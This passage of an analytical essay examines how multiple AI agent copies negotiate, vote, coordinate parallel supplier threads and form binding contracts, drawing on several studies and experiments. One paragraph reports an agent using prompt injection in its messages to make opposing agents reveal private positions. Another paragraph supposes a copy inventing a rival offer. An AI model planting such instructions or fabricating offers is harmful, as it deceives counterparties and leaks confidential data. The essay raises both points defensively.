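Both sides had instructions to reject any contract with a negative expected profit. When each model bargained with itself, the three weakest models still agreed to such contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the three strongest. Most of the failures came from GPT-4o-mini (36.2 per cent) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0 per cent), the only two models that did not reason before answering.

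In 109 of the 138 loss-making agreements, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. This might happen, for example, when the buyer orders 80 units and demand averages 80. If demand follows a normal distribution with the study's standard deviation of 10, the buyer will sell only about 76 units on average, because it sometimes has units left over and can never sell more than 80. Its expected revenue is therefore $4,561. A copy that just multiplies 80 by $60 gets $4,800, and would agree to pay $4,700 at an expected loss of $139.

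A vote would correct most arithmetic slips, but it wouldn't help if every copy forgot about unsold units. Liang and Xu's failure rates are averages over many negotiations, so they don't show which kind of mistake is more common. In either case, a program can calculate both profits from the formulas, and Liang and Xu consider such a check necessary for the weaker models. The cleaning firm could likewise have copies find the charges in the contract and a program add them up and compare the total with €50,000.

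### Estimating a price

A seller should check whether its copies' price estimates scatter or share a bias before it averages them. Two sales of a lab-grown ruby in Anthropic's Project Deal show why.

For this experiment, Claude interviewed 69 employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Agents then traded for them without consulting them, in four parallel markets. In two markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then exchanged the goods in person.

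An Opus agent asked $60 for the ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer bargain it down to $35. If Haiku nearly always values the ruby at about $40, averaging estimates from five copies would also give about $40, and the seller would do better to look up what similar stones have sold for. If its estimates range from $25 to $80, the low price was partly bad luck and averaging would have helped. One sale by each model isn't enough to tell which is true, but five fresh estimates from Haiku would give some indication.

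An asking price also affects what buyers offer, so it is more than an estimate. Participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. The firm's copies can estimate what the desks would sell for, but choosing how far above that figure to start is a strategic decision.

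### What the principal would prefer

Copies can agree on what to buy without any information about the buyer's taste. In October 2026, Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* gave three Claude models the same list of 20 coffees and asked each 50 times to choose one. The request contained only the words "coffee beans". Opus 5 chose the same medium roast 48 times, calling it the safest choice for a shopper who had stated no preference. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews. This is one journalist's test, but if a copy of Opus 5 picks the medium roast 96 per cent of the time, a majority of five picks it 99.9 per cent of the time, whether or not the shopper likes medium roasts.

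Escalating when copies disagree fails here because the copies nearly always agree. The operator can instead ask them to quote the words in the mandate that settle the question. The copies can vote on whether such words exist, because that does have a right answer. If there are none, the delegate should ask the principal, or use its default if little is at stake, as in buying a bag of coffee.

A short conversation may not tell a delegate much about its principal. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each gave away a book, and an agent traded on their behalf for one they might enjoy. Each person talked to Claude about their reading for about five minutes, then the person and the agent separately ranked ten books. The agent put two books in the same order as its principal 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a random ranking. Anthropic considers this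 surprisingly good for such a short chat. It also found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about people, not because they traded badly.

More copies would not supply that information. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chat settles the order of 22 per cent of the pairs, and that on the rest every copy follows the model's default, which is right half the time. Each copy is then right on 22 per cent plus half of the remaining 78, or 61 per cent of pairs, and so is a vote among any number of copies. If a longer chat settled half of the pairs, both would be right on 75 per cent. Real copies would vary somewhat in their rankings, so a vote might help a little, but asking the principal one more question would probably help more.

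In Project Deal, an agent bought one participant a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic notes that a human probably wouldn't have bought it twice, but also that the agent had modelled his taste remarkably well. Five copies of the agent might well have voted for the same snowboard for the same reasons. Asking him whether he needed another would have prevented the purchase, but the experiment didn't let agents consult anyone once trading began, a restriction Anthropic says real agents shouldn't have.

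### When to refuse a low offer

Some strategic moves work best when the other side can't predict them. Suppose the firm often sells similar lots of used desks to dealers. Half of the dealers can pay no more than €750 for a lot. The other half could resell it for €1,500 and would pay €1,200, but they may offer €750 and pretend they can't afford more. If the firm refuses an offer, it sells the lot elsewhere for €500.

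A dealer who can afford €1,200 earns €300 by offering it. By offering €750, the same dealer earns €750 if the firm accepts and nothing if it refuses. If the firm refuses such offers with probability r, and dealers learn roughly how often it does so, pretending earns them 750(1−r) on average. That is no more than €300 once r reaches 0.6. A refusal rate of 60 per cent is therefore just enough to make pretending pointless, if we assume that a dealer who would earn the same either way makes the honest offer. The firm's average income per lot is then

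½ · 1,200 + ½ · (750(1−r) + 500r) = 975 − 125r,

or €900 at r = 0.6. Refusing more often only loses sales to dealers who really can't pay more.

If the operator tells each copy to refuse €750 with a probability of 60 per cent and the coordinator follows the majority, five copies will refuse 68 per cent of the time and twenty-five copies 85 per cent. As in Condorcet's theorem, majority voting makes the more likely choice even more likely. But neither choice is right on its own here, so voting only moves the refusal rate away from the 60 per cent the operator chose.

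The damage is greater when the best refusal rate is below one half. If the better-off dealers' honest offer is €1,050, they earn €450 from it, and a refusal rate of 40 per cent is enough to deter them from pretending. The table compares the two cases.

| Copies voting | Refusals, best rate 60% | Income per lot | Refusals, best rate 40% | Income per lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | €900 | 40% | €850 |
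| 5 | 68% | €890 | 32% | €671 |
| 25 | 85% | €869 | 15% | €712 |

When the best refusal rate is 60 per cent, voting costs the firm a little because it refuses too many honest low offers. When the best rate is 40 per cent, voting makes refusals so rare that every dealer offers €750. Voting makes the firm easier for dealers to predict in both cases. In the first case, someone who always bets on a refusal is right 60 per cent of the time against one copy and 85 per cent of the time against twenty-five.

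Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. If a copy chooses between "accept" and "refuse" as single tokens, and refuses 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, it will refuse 69 per cent of the time at 0.5 and always at 0.

Voting on each offer wouldn't find the right policy. If the choice is between €750 from this dealer and €500 elsewhere, every copy should vote to accept, and for that one sale they would be correct. The reason to refuse is the effect on later offers. The operator should therefore ask the copies what the dealers can afford, how many of them are likely to be pretending and what refusal rate would deter them. These are questions of fact and calculation, so voting or averaging can help. The coordinator then draws one random number and refuses the offer if the number is below the chosen rate.

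An ordinary program should make the draw, because a model told to refuse 60 per cent of the time may not do so. The program should draw only once for each dealer and lot. If a dealer could send the same €750 offer three times and get a new draw each time, the firm would accept it 78 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6³). The coordinator also has to keep the drawn number secret, or the dealer could know in advance whether a low offer will succeed.

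Most moves in a negotiation need to fit together but don't need to be random. Suppose two copies want to offer the cleaning supplier €40,000 and then raise the offer in steps, while three want to offer €46,000 and hold firm. The €46,000 offer wins the opening vote. If fresh copies vote on the next message, a majority may decide to raise the offer. The firm would then have started high and also conceded, which none of the first five copies proposed. The copies should therefore vote on whole plans, and one copy should carry out the winning plan.

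### Bad luck and bad habits

Running the same negotiation repeatedly can show whether a delegate's poor result was bad luck or a tendency of the model. Project Deal's parallel markets provide some evidence of both. In an all-Opus market, an agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and in a mixed market a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. But this is a single pair of sales, so much of the gap could be chance.

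The averages are more reliable. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, once with Opus as the seller's agent and once with Haiku. Opus got $3.64 more per item on average (p = 0.011). For 44 pairs, that p-value implies the price differences had a standard deviation of about $9, so an item's sale price depended more on other circumstances than on the seller's model. If the differences were roughly normally distributed, Haiku would have got the better price for about a third of the items.

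Votes among the seller's copies could remove only part of that $9. The buyer might have been a different person or had an agent on a different model, and the marketplace gave agents their turns in a random order. The two all-Opus markets would give a cleaner measure of luck, since the models didn't change between them. But in the main text of its report, Anthropic uses the repeated markets to compare models and doesn't give the difference in an item's price between the two all-Opus markets.

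The participants could hardly tell which model had represented them. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results Haiku got them. So a firm can't rely on its manager's impression of a few deals to discover that its delegate bargains badly.

It may take a hundred or more negotiations to find out which instructions work best. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. The agents took part in about 120,000 negotiations over the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. Before the final, the researchers drew random samples from earlier results to simulate competitions of different sizes. Each agent typically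 needed 100 to 200 negotiations for the same agent to win at least 95 per cent of the simulated competitions. Both the choice of opponents and the model's sampling contributed to the randomness.

The instructions made lasting differences. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but got less out of each one, while more dominant agents got more. Five copies with the same warm instructions would all tend to concede too much, and a vote among them probably wouldn't correct that. But the firm could use its copies before the real negotiation to test each draft of the mandate in 200 practice negotiations and compare the average results. It would learn most from practice opponents that resemble its real suppliers.

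Liang and Xu's study is better suited to finding habits because each model played 240 negotiations, 15 under each of 16 sets of conditions, at a temperature of 1.0, so chance has little effect on the averages. Liang and Xu compare these averages with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's, given what it can infer from the offers so far. The prompts gave each side a discount factor to represent its patience. With a factor of 0.9, for example, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now. The table shows the main departures from equilibrium when models bargained with themselves.

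| Measure | Equilibrium | Models | Would more copies help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-making contracts | None | 19.2% for the weakest models, none for the strongest | Yes, if the copies' mistakes differ |
| Rounds to agreement | 1.25 | 2.98 | Probably not |
| Buyer's share when the seller is much more patient | 13% | 40% | No |
| Buyer's share when the buyer is much more patient | 91% | 71% | No |
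| Buyer's average share, by provider | Does not depend on provider | OpenAI 40%, Google 50%, Alibaba 70% | No, but another model might |

All nine models moved towards an even split when the equilibrium was lopsided. If each copy tends to propose close to half, the average of their proposals will also be close to half. Sellers that made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint between high and low demand, whereas the equilibrium offer would have led the buyer to reveal whether demand was high or low. Averaging offers from several copies would still give about 60.

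A delegate that takes longer to agree may still get a good deal. GPT-5.2 took longer to agree when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini than when it bought from GPT-5-mini, but its average profit as seller was $931, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini. A round between two models takes only seconds, so delay matters mainly if a person has to approve each offer. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason shortened its negotiations but didn't change how the two sides divided the gains.

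The effect of the provider also depends on the opponent. Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 54 per cent of the gains as a buyer against itself, but 67 per cent against the strongest OpenAI and Alibaba models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent as a seller against the Google and OpenAI models. Adding copies of Qwen3-Max would give a firm more sellers with the same weakness, so the firm should try another model, preferably against the kind of agent its customers use.

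Changing the mandate can also help, depending on what is changed. The patience figures accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the buyer's share that Liang and Xu's design could explain. In Project Swap, by contrast, instructions about how to behave made little difference. According to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, half of the agents had to be ruthless and the others also had to make sure that everyone got a book. Being ruthless raised an agent's score by 0.02, while using Opus instead of Haiku raised it by 0.12, on a scale that Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* describes as running from 0 to 1. The score came from a ranking by Claude, so the owners may have seen the benefit differently. A likely explanation is that an instruction to be ruthless does not change what a deal is worth to the agent, whereas a patience figure does, and both sides in Liang and Xu's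 study knew the figures.

Anthropic re-ran each of Project Swap's markets dozens of times, so the stronger model's advantage is unlikely to be luck. But a difference in average results can still come from random mistakes in individual moves. Suppose a weaker model accepts a poor counteroffer 10 per cent of the time, at random. It will do worse over many negotiations, yet a majority of five copies would almost never accept that counteroffer. If the model instead misjudges one kind of counteroffer every time and handles the rest correctly, its average result could be the same, but a vote would change nothing.

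The firm can test whether a vote would have helped by giving 20 fresh copies the same mandate and the conversation up to the move that cost it money, then counting how many accept the poor counteroffer. If two accept, a vote would almost certainly have prevented the mistake. If eighteen accept, the firm needs a different model or a clearer mandate.

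## Negotiating with many counterparties at once

A firm hiring a cleaning company can get a lower price by having each copy of its delegate negotiate with a different supplier, even if the copies bargain no better than a single delegate would. Cleaning companies differ in wages, spare staff and distance from the firm's offices, so some will accept a lower price than others.

### Why asking more suppliers lowers the price

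Suppose each supplier's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be anywhere between €40,000 and €60,000 a year, independently of the others'. With n suppliers, all of these prices are above some figure x with probability ((60,000 − x)/20,000)ⁿ. Integrating this probability over the range and adding €40,000 gives the expected lowest price:

40,000 + 20,000/(n + 1).

The expected price is €50,000 with one supplier, €44,000 with four and €42,000 with nine. Each extra supplier lowers it by less than the one before, from €3,333 for the second to €182 for the tenth.

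The gain comes from differences between the suppliers, so it shrinks if they resemble each other. For example, suppose half of the €20,000 range comes from something they share, such as local wages, and half from each supplier's own circumstances. One supplier's price still averages €50,000, but the expected lowest price from nine suppliers drops only to €46,000.

A wider search also gives the delegate more chances to make mistakes. If it overlooks a surcharge in one contract out of twenty, it has a 37 per cent chance of doing so at least once in nine contracts. The misread offer looks cheaper than it is, which makes the firm more likely to choose it. Random errors have a similar effect. If nine contracts really cost the same and the delegate's estimates scatter around that cost with a standard deviation of €1,000, the lowest estimate will be about €1,500 too low on average. The firm should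 therefore have the manager reread the winning contract before signing, which takes one reading instead of nine.

### One coordinator and many threads

*Intelligent Agents for Automated One-to-Many e-Commerce Negotiation* (Rahwan, Kowalczyk and Pham, 2002) describes a system of several negotiating agents and a coordinating agent. After each round, the negotiators report to the coordinator, which evaluates their progress and sends them new instructions. The researchers tested a prototype on the purchase of personal computers.

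Nguyen (2005), in *A heuristic model for concurrent bilateral negotiations in incomplete information settings*, developed this design further. His coordinator first chooses a strategy for each thread. A thread can concede quickly, concede steadily or hold firm until the deadline is near. The coordinator has estimates of how often each strategy leads to a deal with each type of seller, and of how good those deals are for the buyer on a scale from 0 to 1, called utility. It picks the strategy with the highest expected utility,

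Σ (chance of this type of seller) × (chance of a deal) × (utility of the deal),

summed over the types of seller. Suppose holding firm is worth 0.48 against sellers who concede easily and 0.12 against the rest, while conceding quickly is worth 0.36 and 0.18. If half of the sellers concede easily, holding firm is better, by 0.30 to 0.27. If only 30 per cent do, conceding quickly is slightly better.

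During the negotiation, the coordinator compares each seller's latest concession with the one before and changes the thread's strategy if the seller turns out to be a different type. In Nguyen's simulations, this worked best about a third of the way through, when the threads had seen enough offers to judge the sellers and still had time to act on that judgment. The buyer did better the tougher it was with sellers who conceded easily.

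When one thread reaches a deal, the coordinator gives all the others a new walk-away price. For example, if a supplier agrees to €47,000, the cleaning firm's other threads stop considering anything above that. A better offer doesn't change the limit until it becomes a deal. The lower limit keeps threads from wasting time on worse deals, but it can also rule out a deal the firm would need if the first one fell through.

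Nguyen compared this system with a buyer who negotiated with the same sellers one at a time and also used the best deal so far as the new limit. Negotiating with all of them at once raised the buyer's utility by only 1.5 to 2.5 per cent. The number of sellers had a much larger effect, as the table shows. The last column gives the best possible result for a buyer who knows every seller's preferences and strategy.

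| Sellers | Utility with Nguyen's coordinator | Utility with perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Going from five sellers to thirty raised the buyer's utility by 25 per cent, so most of the benefit of parallel threads comes from making it practical to approach that many sellers. A buyer who negotiates with all thirty at once finishes by the latest deadline, but negotiating with them in turn may take up to thirty times as long, and the first offers may have expired by then. Parallel threads helped less when the buyer had fewer than 15 rounds, because deals came too late to influence the other threads.

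Nguyen's coordinator also did 6 to 8 per cent better than the best of three simpler rules based on Rahwan and colleagues' work. Under that rule, every thread runs to the end, but when one reaches a deal, the others are told so that they don't accept anything worse. The sellers in these tests were simple programs that never changed their strategies, so real suppliers may be harder to classify.

### Setting one target for every thread

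Williams, Robu and colleagues (2012), in *Negotiating Concurrently with Unknown Opponents in Complex, Real-Time Domains*, dropped the fixed types of seller. Each thread predicts from the offers so far how much its opponent will concede. The coordinator then chooses a target utility u that maximises

u × (1 − Π(1 − Pᵢ(u))),

where Pᵢ(u) is the probability that opponent i will accept an offer worth u to the buyer. The expression in brackets is the probability that at least one opponent accepts.

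The same calculation shows how the cleaning firm can use competition. Suppose the suppliers' lowest acceptable prices are again spread evenly between €40,000 and €60,000, and the firm demands the same price from every supplier. If none accepts, it pays €50,000 elsewhere.

| Suppliers | Best price to demand | Chance that at least one accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €45,000 | 25% |
| 4 | €44,100 | 60% |
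| 9 | €43,100 | 79% |

With more suppliers, the firm can demand a lower price and is still more likely to get it.

Williams and colleagues tested their strategy against two to seven opponents taken from the finalists of a 2011 competition for negotiating programs. It achieved 13 to 26 per cent more utility than an adapted version of Nguyen and Jennings's strategy, and the advantage grew with the number of opponents. Giving each thread its own target did no better than using one target for all of them, partly because the extra calculation left less time for making offers, so a firm can probably start with a simple coordinator.

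None of these negotiators used language models. Liang and Xu's study did, but it had one buyer facing one seller, so the results don't show how much a coordinator would add. In Project Deal, competition between buyers raised the price of the ruby, but that was a single sale.

Companies already use AI to negotiate with many suppliers. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) also names Maersk and Vodafone. But a retailer that buys different goods from a thousand suppliers needs a thousand contracts, whereas the cleaning firm's threads compete to provide a single contract.

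### Combining deals from several suppliers

Some purchases lie between these two cases because no single supplier can provide everything. *Bargaining Chips* (Baarslag, Elfrink and colleagues, 2021) studies a buyer who can combine several deals. In an example adapted from the paper, the firm needs ten office chairs, and four sellers offer six, eight, five and five. The result depends on how the coordinator chooses among these offers.

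| How the coordinator decides | Deals accepted | Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| On each offer as it arrives | 6 and 5 | 11 |
| After all four arrive, adding one deal at a time | 8 | 8 |
| After all four arrive, comparing every combination | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| On each offer as it arrives, telling other threads how many chairs are still missing | 6 and 3 | 9 |

In the last row, the second seller offers three chairs instead of eight because its thread asks for only the missing four.

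Baarslag and colleagues ran more than 20,000 simulations with ten sellers and ten kinds of item. Waiting and comparing combinations of offers worked well if offers stayed open. When offers could expire, deciding immediately and updating the other threads worked better. For a buyer who wanted only one deal, waiting was better in every case, because the buyer could then choose among 7.5 deals on average. The cleaning firm needs one contract, so it should usually let its threads finish before it picks a supplier.

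### When two suppliers accept

Nguyen's first system assumed that deals bound only the seller, so the buyer could collect several and keep the best. Suppliers are unlikely to agree to that. If deals bind both sides, two threads can each get an offer accepted, leaving the firm owing two companies for the same cleaning.

Suppose nine threads each send a supplier an offer that becomes a contract as soon as the supplier accepts it, and each supplier has a 20 per cent chance of accepting. If the suppliers decide independently, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least two will accept. The coordinator can't rely on withdrawing the remaining offers after the first acceptance, because a second may arrive before it can do so.

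One solution is tentative acceptance. *An Extended Protocol for Multiple-Issue Concurrent Negotiation* (Dang and Huhns, 2005) borrows the idea from databases, where a coordinator asks every machine whether it is ready to record a change and only then tells them all to record it. A buyer who likes an offer sends that seller a "pre-accept" and the others a "pre-reject". The chosen seller replies with a formal proposal, while the others can each make one more offer. The buyer accepts the proposal if it is still the best. If the chosen seller has made its terms worse, the buyer rejects the proposal and pre-accepts the best rival. This stops sellers from winning the first stage with an offer they don't intend to honour.

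Williams and colleagues use a shorter version. When one side accepts an offer, the other must confirm before the contract binds either of them. If three suppliers accept at once, the cleaning firm confirms one and ends the other two threads. It must also not accept one supplier's offer while waiting for another to confirm, or it could end up with two contracts. Either side can withdraw before the confirmation, so the firm may end up with no contract. If it then has to pay €50,000 instead of €48,000, it loses €2,000, far less than a second contract would cost.

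A firm has more control when a single step approves every deal. *Autonomous Bidding & Coordinated Acceptance in One-to-Many Negotiations*, by Koça, Baarslag and Jonker, describes a design in which every message passes through a coordinator. The coordinator forwards ordinary bids unchanged, but when a negotiator or a seller tries to accept, it decides whether the deal goes ahead. To do so, it estimates the outcomes of the other negotiations and compares the best total result with and without this deal. Each negotiator has no information about the other negotiations, so a firm could use a delegate designed for one-to-one bargaining without changing it.

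This simplicity lowers the team's utility. In simulations with perfect estimates and negotiators who always got the best available deal for themselves, the team achieved a utility of 0.68, which is 87 per cent of the 0.78 achieved by a central planner that knew every acceptable deal. Another drawback is that the coordinator has to end a thread whenever it refuses a deal, because the negotiator treats the negotiation as finished. A language-model copy might avoid this, since the operator can restart it from the transcript with a new instruction.

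### Paying to withdraw

The firm could also sign early and buy its way out if something better appears. Contracts that allow this in exchange for a fixed fee are known as levelled commitment contracts. Nguyen and Jennings (2004), in *Reasoning about commitments in multiple concurrent negotiations*, added them to the coordinator design. Either side can withdraw for any reason, and the fee rises as the deadline approaches because a replacement becomes harder to find:

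fee = V × (f₀ + (t − tₐ)/(t_max − tₐ) × (f_max − f₀)).

V is the value of the deal, tₐ the time of the agreement, t the time of withdrawal and t_max the deadline. The rate starts at f₀ and ends at f_max. Nguyen and Jennings measure V in utility, but two companies would probably use the contract price.

Suppose the firm agrees on day 6 to pay €48,000, the deadline is day 10, and the rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent. If the firm withdraws on day 9, three quarters of the way to the deadline, the rate is 8.75 per cent and the fee is €4,200. A new offer is worth taking only if it is below €43,800. An offer of €44,500 would have been worth taking on day 7, when the fee was €3,000, but not on day 9.

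Nguyen and Jennings's buyer also considers what it might get by waiting. It divides the new deal's utility, after the fee, by the best offer it expects next from any other seller, then multiplies the result by the share of the available time that has passed. It accepts the deal only if the product exceeds a threshold. Early in the negotiation, a deal therefore has to be much better than the expected alternatives.

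In the simulations, high fees hurt the buyer. When the fee rose from 5 to 100 per cent of the deal's value, the buyer's utility fell from 0.63 to 0.40 with sellers who never withdrew. With sellers who withdrew whenever they got a better offer, it fell from 0.61 to 0.46, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal dropped from 97 to 84 per cent. The fee tied the buyer to an early deal, and the seller could then withdraw when the buyer had little time to find another. These sellers apparently withdrew regardless of the fee, but a high fee would probably keep many real suppliers from withdrawing.

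Patient buyers, who accepted only offers that compared well with what they expected next, got better deals than buyers who took any improvement, and reached at least as many. These results contradict Nguyen and Jennings's own conclusion that a buyer who wants more agreements should be greedier.

The cleaning firm may not need the right to withdraw from a deal for a fee. When Williams and colleagues made the withdrawal fee infinite, utility fell by no more than 0.04. If the firm can keep several offers open and sign once at the end, it gets nearly the same result without negotiating a withdrawal clause with every supplier.

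### Who owes the money when software agrees

A firm usually can't escape a second contract by saying that nobody there knew about it. Section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, allows the electronic agents of two parties to form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. The same applies when an electronic agent deals with a person. Ordinary contract law then determines the terms.

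The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. It also bars a counterparty from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the counterparty knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. The model law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

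The rule for surprises probably wouldn't help a firm whose threads had accepted two suppliers, because each supplier would have seen a normal acceptance of a normal offer and had no reason to suspect a mistake. The rule might help if a delegate agreed to pay €480,000 for a €48,000 contract, because the supplier should have noticed the mistake.

An internal rule that only the coordinator may sign gives limited protection if the suppliers don't know about it. Each thread should therefore say at the start that its messages are not binding and that only a confirmation from the coordinator creates a contract. Threads can also ask suppliers for offers instead of making them, so that the firm always decides whether to accept. If the firm still ends up with two contracts that have no withdrawal clause, it can't leave one by paying a fixed fee, and the supplier it drops may claim damages.

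### One fault in a hundred deals

A retailer that really does want a hundred contracts faces a different risk. Suppose its delegate signs 100 deals and misjudges the cost of each by a random amount with a standard deviation of €100. If the errors are independent, overpayments and savings mostly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is 100 × √100 = €1,000. If the errors have a correlation ρ, the total's standard deviation is

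σ × √(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)),

where σ is the standard deviation for one deal and n the number of deals. At a ρ of 0.3, this is about €5,500, more than five times as much.

Signing more deals doesn't average out the part of the error that the copies share. With 1,000 deals, independent errors would amount to about €3 per deal on average, but at a ρ of 0.3 the figure stays near €55, as with 100 deals. Liang and Xu likewise warn that automation can multiply systematic errors along with the gains.

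People repeat their mistakes too, but a company with several buyers spreads the risk. Suppose ten people each sign ten of the 100 deals, and each person's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another but none with a colleague's. The total's standard deviation is then about €1,900. Colleagues would share some errors, so the real figure would be higher.

These calculations assume that errors average out to zero. If the delegate overpays by €100 every time because it ignores a delivery charge, the retailer loses €10,000 over 100 deals. A price check against the mandate won't catch this if every deal is under its limit.

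The retailer can limit the damage by signing in batches. It could let the delegate sign ten contracts, compare the expected costs with the first invoices, and only then allow the other ninety. At a ρ of 0.3, the shared error is typically about €55 per deal, while the part that varies between deals averages out to about €26 over ten contracts. Ten invoices would therefore often be enough to reveal a serious shared fault. The coordinator also needs a limit on total spending, because a hundred contracts that each meet the mandate can still add up to more than the retailer can afford.

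### What a supplier can learn from one thread

The same consistency helps suppliers predict how a delegate will bargain. Suppose one company owns three cleaning brands and the firm's delegate approaches all of them. The first brand refuses every offer as the delegate raises its bid from €42,000 to €43,500, €45,000 and finally €46,000, where it stops. The other two brands can hold out for €46,000 from the start, even if they would have accepted less. Independent suppliers could do the same by sharing the offers they received, or by practising against the same language model beforehand.

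The coordinator can make this harder by giving the threads different opening offers and concession plans, all within the same mandate. As with refusals of low offers, it should draw each supplier's plan at random, and only once. Treating brands with the same owner as one supplier also reduces the information they can gather and keeps the firm from overestimating how much choice it has, because three brands with a common price policy provide little more competition than one.

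Threads can also leak information directly. In the competition PYMNTS describes, with over 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, one successful agent used prompt injection. It planted instructions in its messages that made its opponents reveal their private negotiating positions. If the cleaning firm's copies can all read a shared record of every negotiation, a supplier that tricks one copy could get every rival's prices.

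Each copy should therefore see only its own supplier's messages and the instructions it needs from the coordinator. Even a new walk-away price can reveal a rival's offer. If a rival offers €46,000 and the coordinator sets every other thread's limit to exactly that amount, a supplier that discovers the limit also learns the rival's price. The coordinator could instead set a rounder and slightly lower target, such as €45,500. Koça and colleagues' negotiators receive no information about other threads. That is safer, but they can't adjust their bids when a better offer arrives elsewhere, which helps explain why their team fell short of the central planner.

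The firm may still want to tell a supplier that it has a better offer. A copy that bargains hard might invent one, which could count as misrepresentation and would damage the firm's reputation if the supplier found out. The coordinator should keep a list of real offers and let a copy mention one only after checking that it is still open and has comparable terms. An offer of €46,000 without the exit right isn't better than €47,000 with it. If an offer passes the check, the copy can truthfully say that the firm has a lower offer on similar terms, without naming the rival or the exact price. If the rival made its offer in confidence, the firm may have to say even less.

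### One buyer under several names

A principal with many copies could also have them pretend to represent different buyers. One copy could test how much a supplier will concede and then drop out, while another negotiates the real contract under a different name.

*The Effect of False-Name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) showed how false names can defeat even a carefully designed market. It studied auctions in which bidders can bid on combinations of items, including the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction. This auction gives the items to the bidders who value them most, and each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because of its presence. Without false names, honest bidding is always the best strategy in this auction.

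Suppose a cleaning company auctions its last two free evenings, Monday and Thursday. A firm bidding for them values each evening at €6,000, so both together are worth €12,000 to it. A rival bidder wants both or neither and values the pair at €8,000. If the firm bids honestly under its own name, it wins both evenings and pays €8,000, the value the rival loses by not getting them.

Suppose the firm bids €6,000 for Monday under one name and €6,000 for Thursday under another. Without the first bidder, the rival would win and gain €8,000. With the first bidder, the others gain only the €6,000 bid for Thursday under the second name. The first bidder therefore pays the difference, €2,000, and so does the second. The firm gets both evenings for €4,000, half what it would pay if it bid honestly.

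False names can also send the items to the wrong buyer. If the firm valued the two evenings at €6,000 in total, the rival should win. But the firm could bid €6,000 under each name, get both evenings for €4,000 and come out €2,000 ahead. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction of this kind can both make false names useless and always give the items to those who value them most.

The theorem applies to auctions for combinations of items, which work differently from ordinary bargaining over one cleaning contract. A supplier dealing with an invented buyer will also want to know who is going to pay. But invented buyers can do harm before anyone signs, for example by making low offers that persuade a supplier that demand is weak. Suppliers can require proof of identity before they negotiate seriously, and a coordinator can require every thread to name the same principal.

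The cleaning firm has to make the same check on its suppliers. If one company operates nine AI agents under nine names, the firm may believe it has compared nine suppliers when it has asked only one. In the earlier example, its expected lowest price would be €50,000 instead of €42,000, however many copies it runs.
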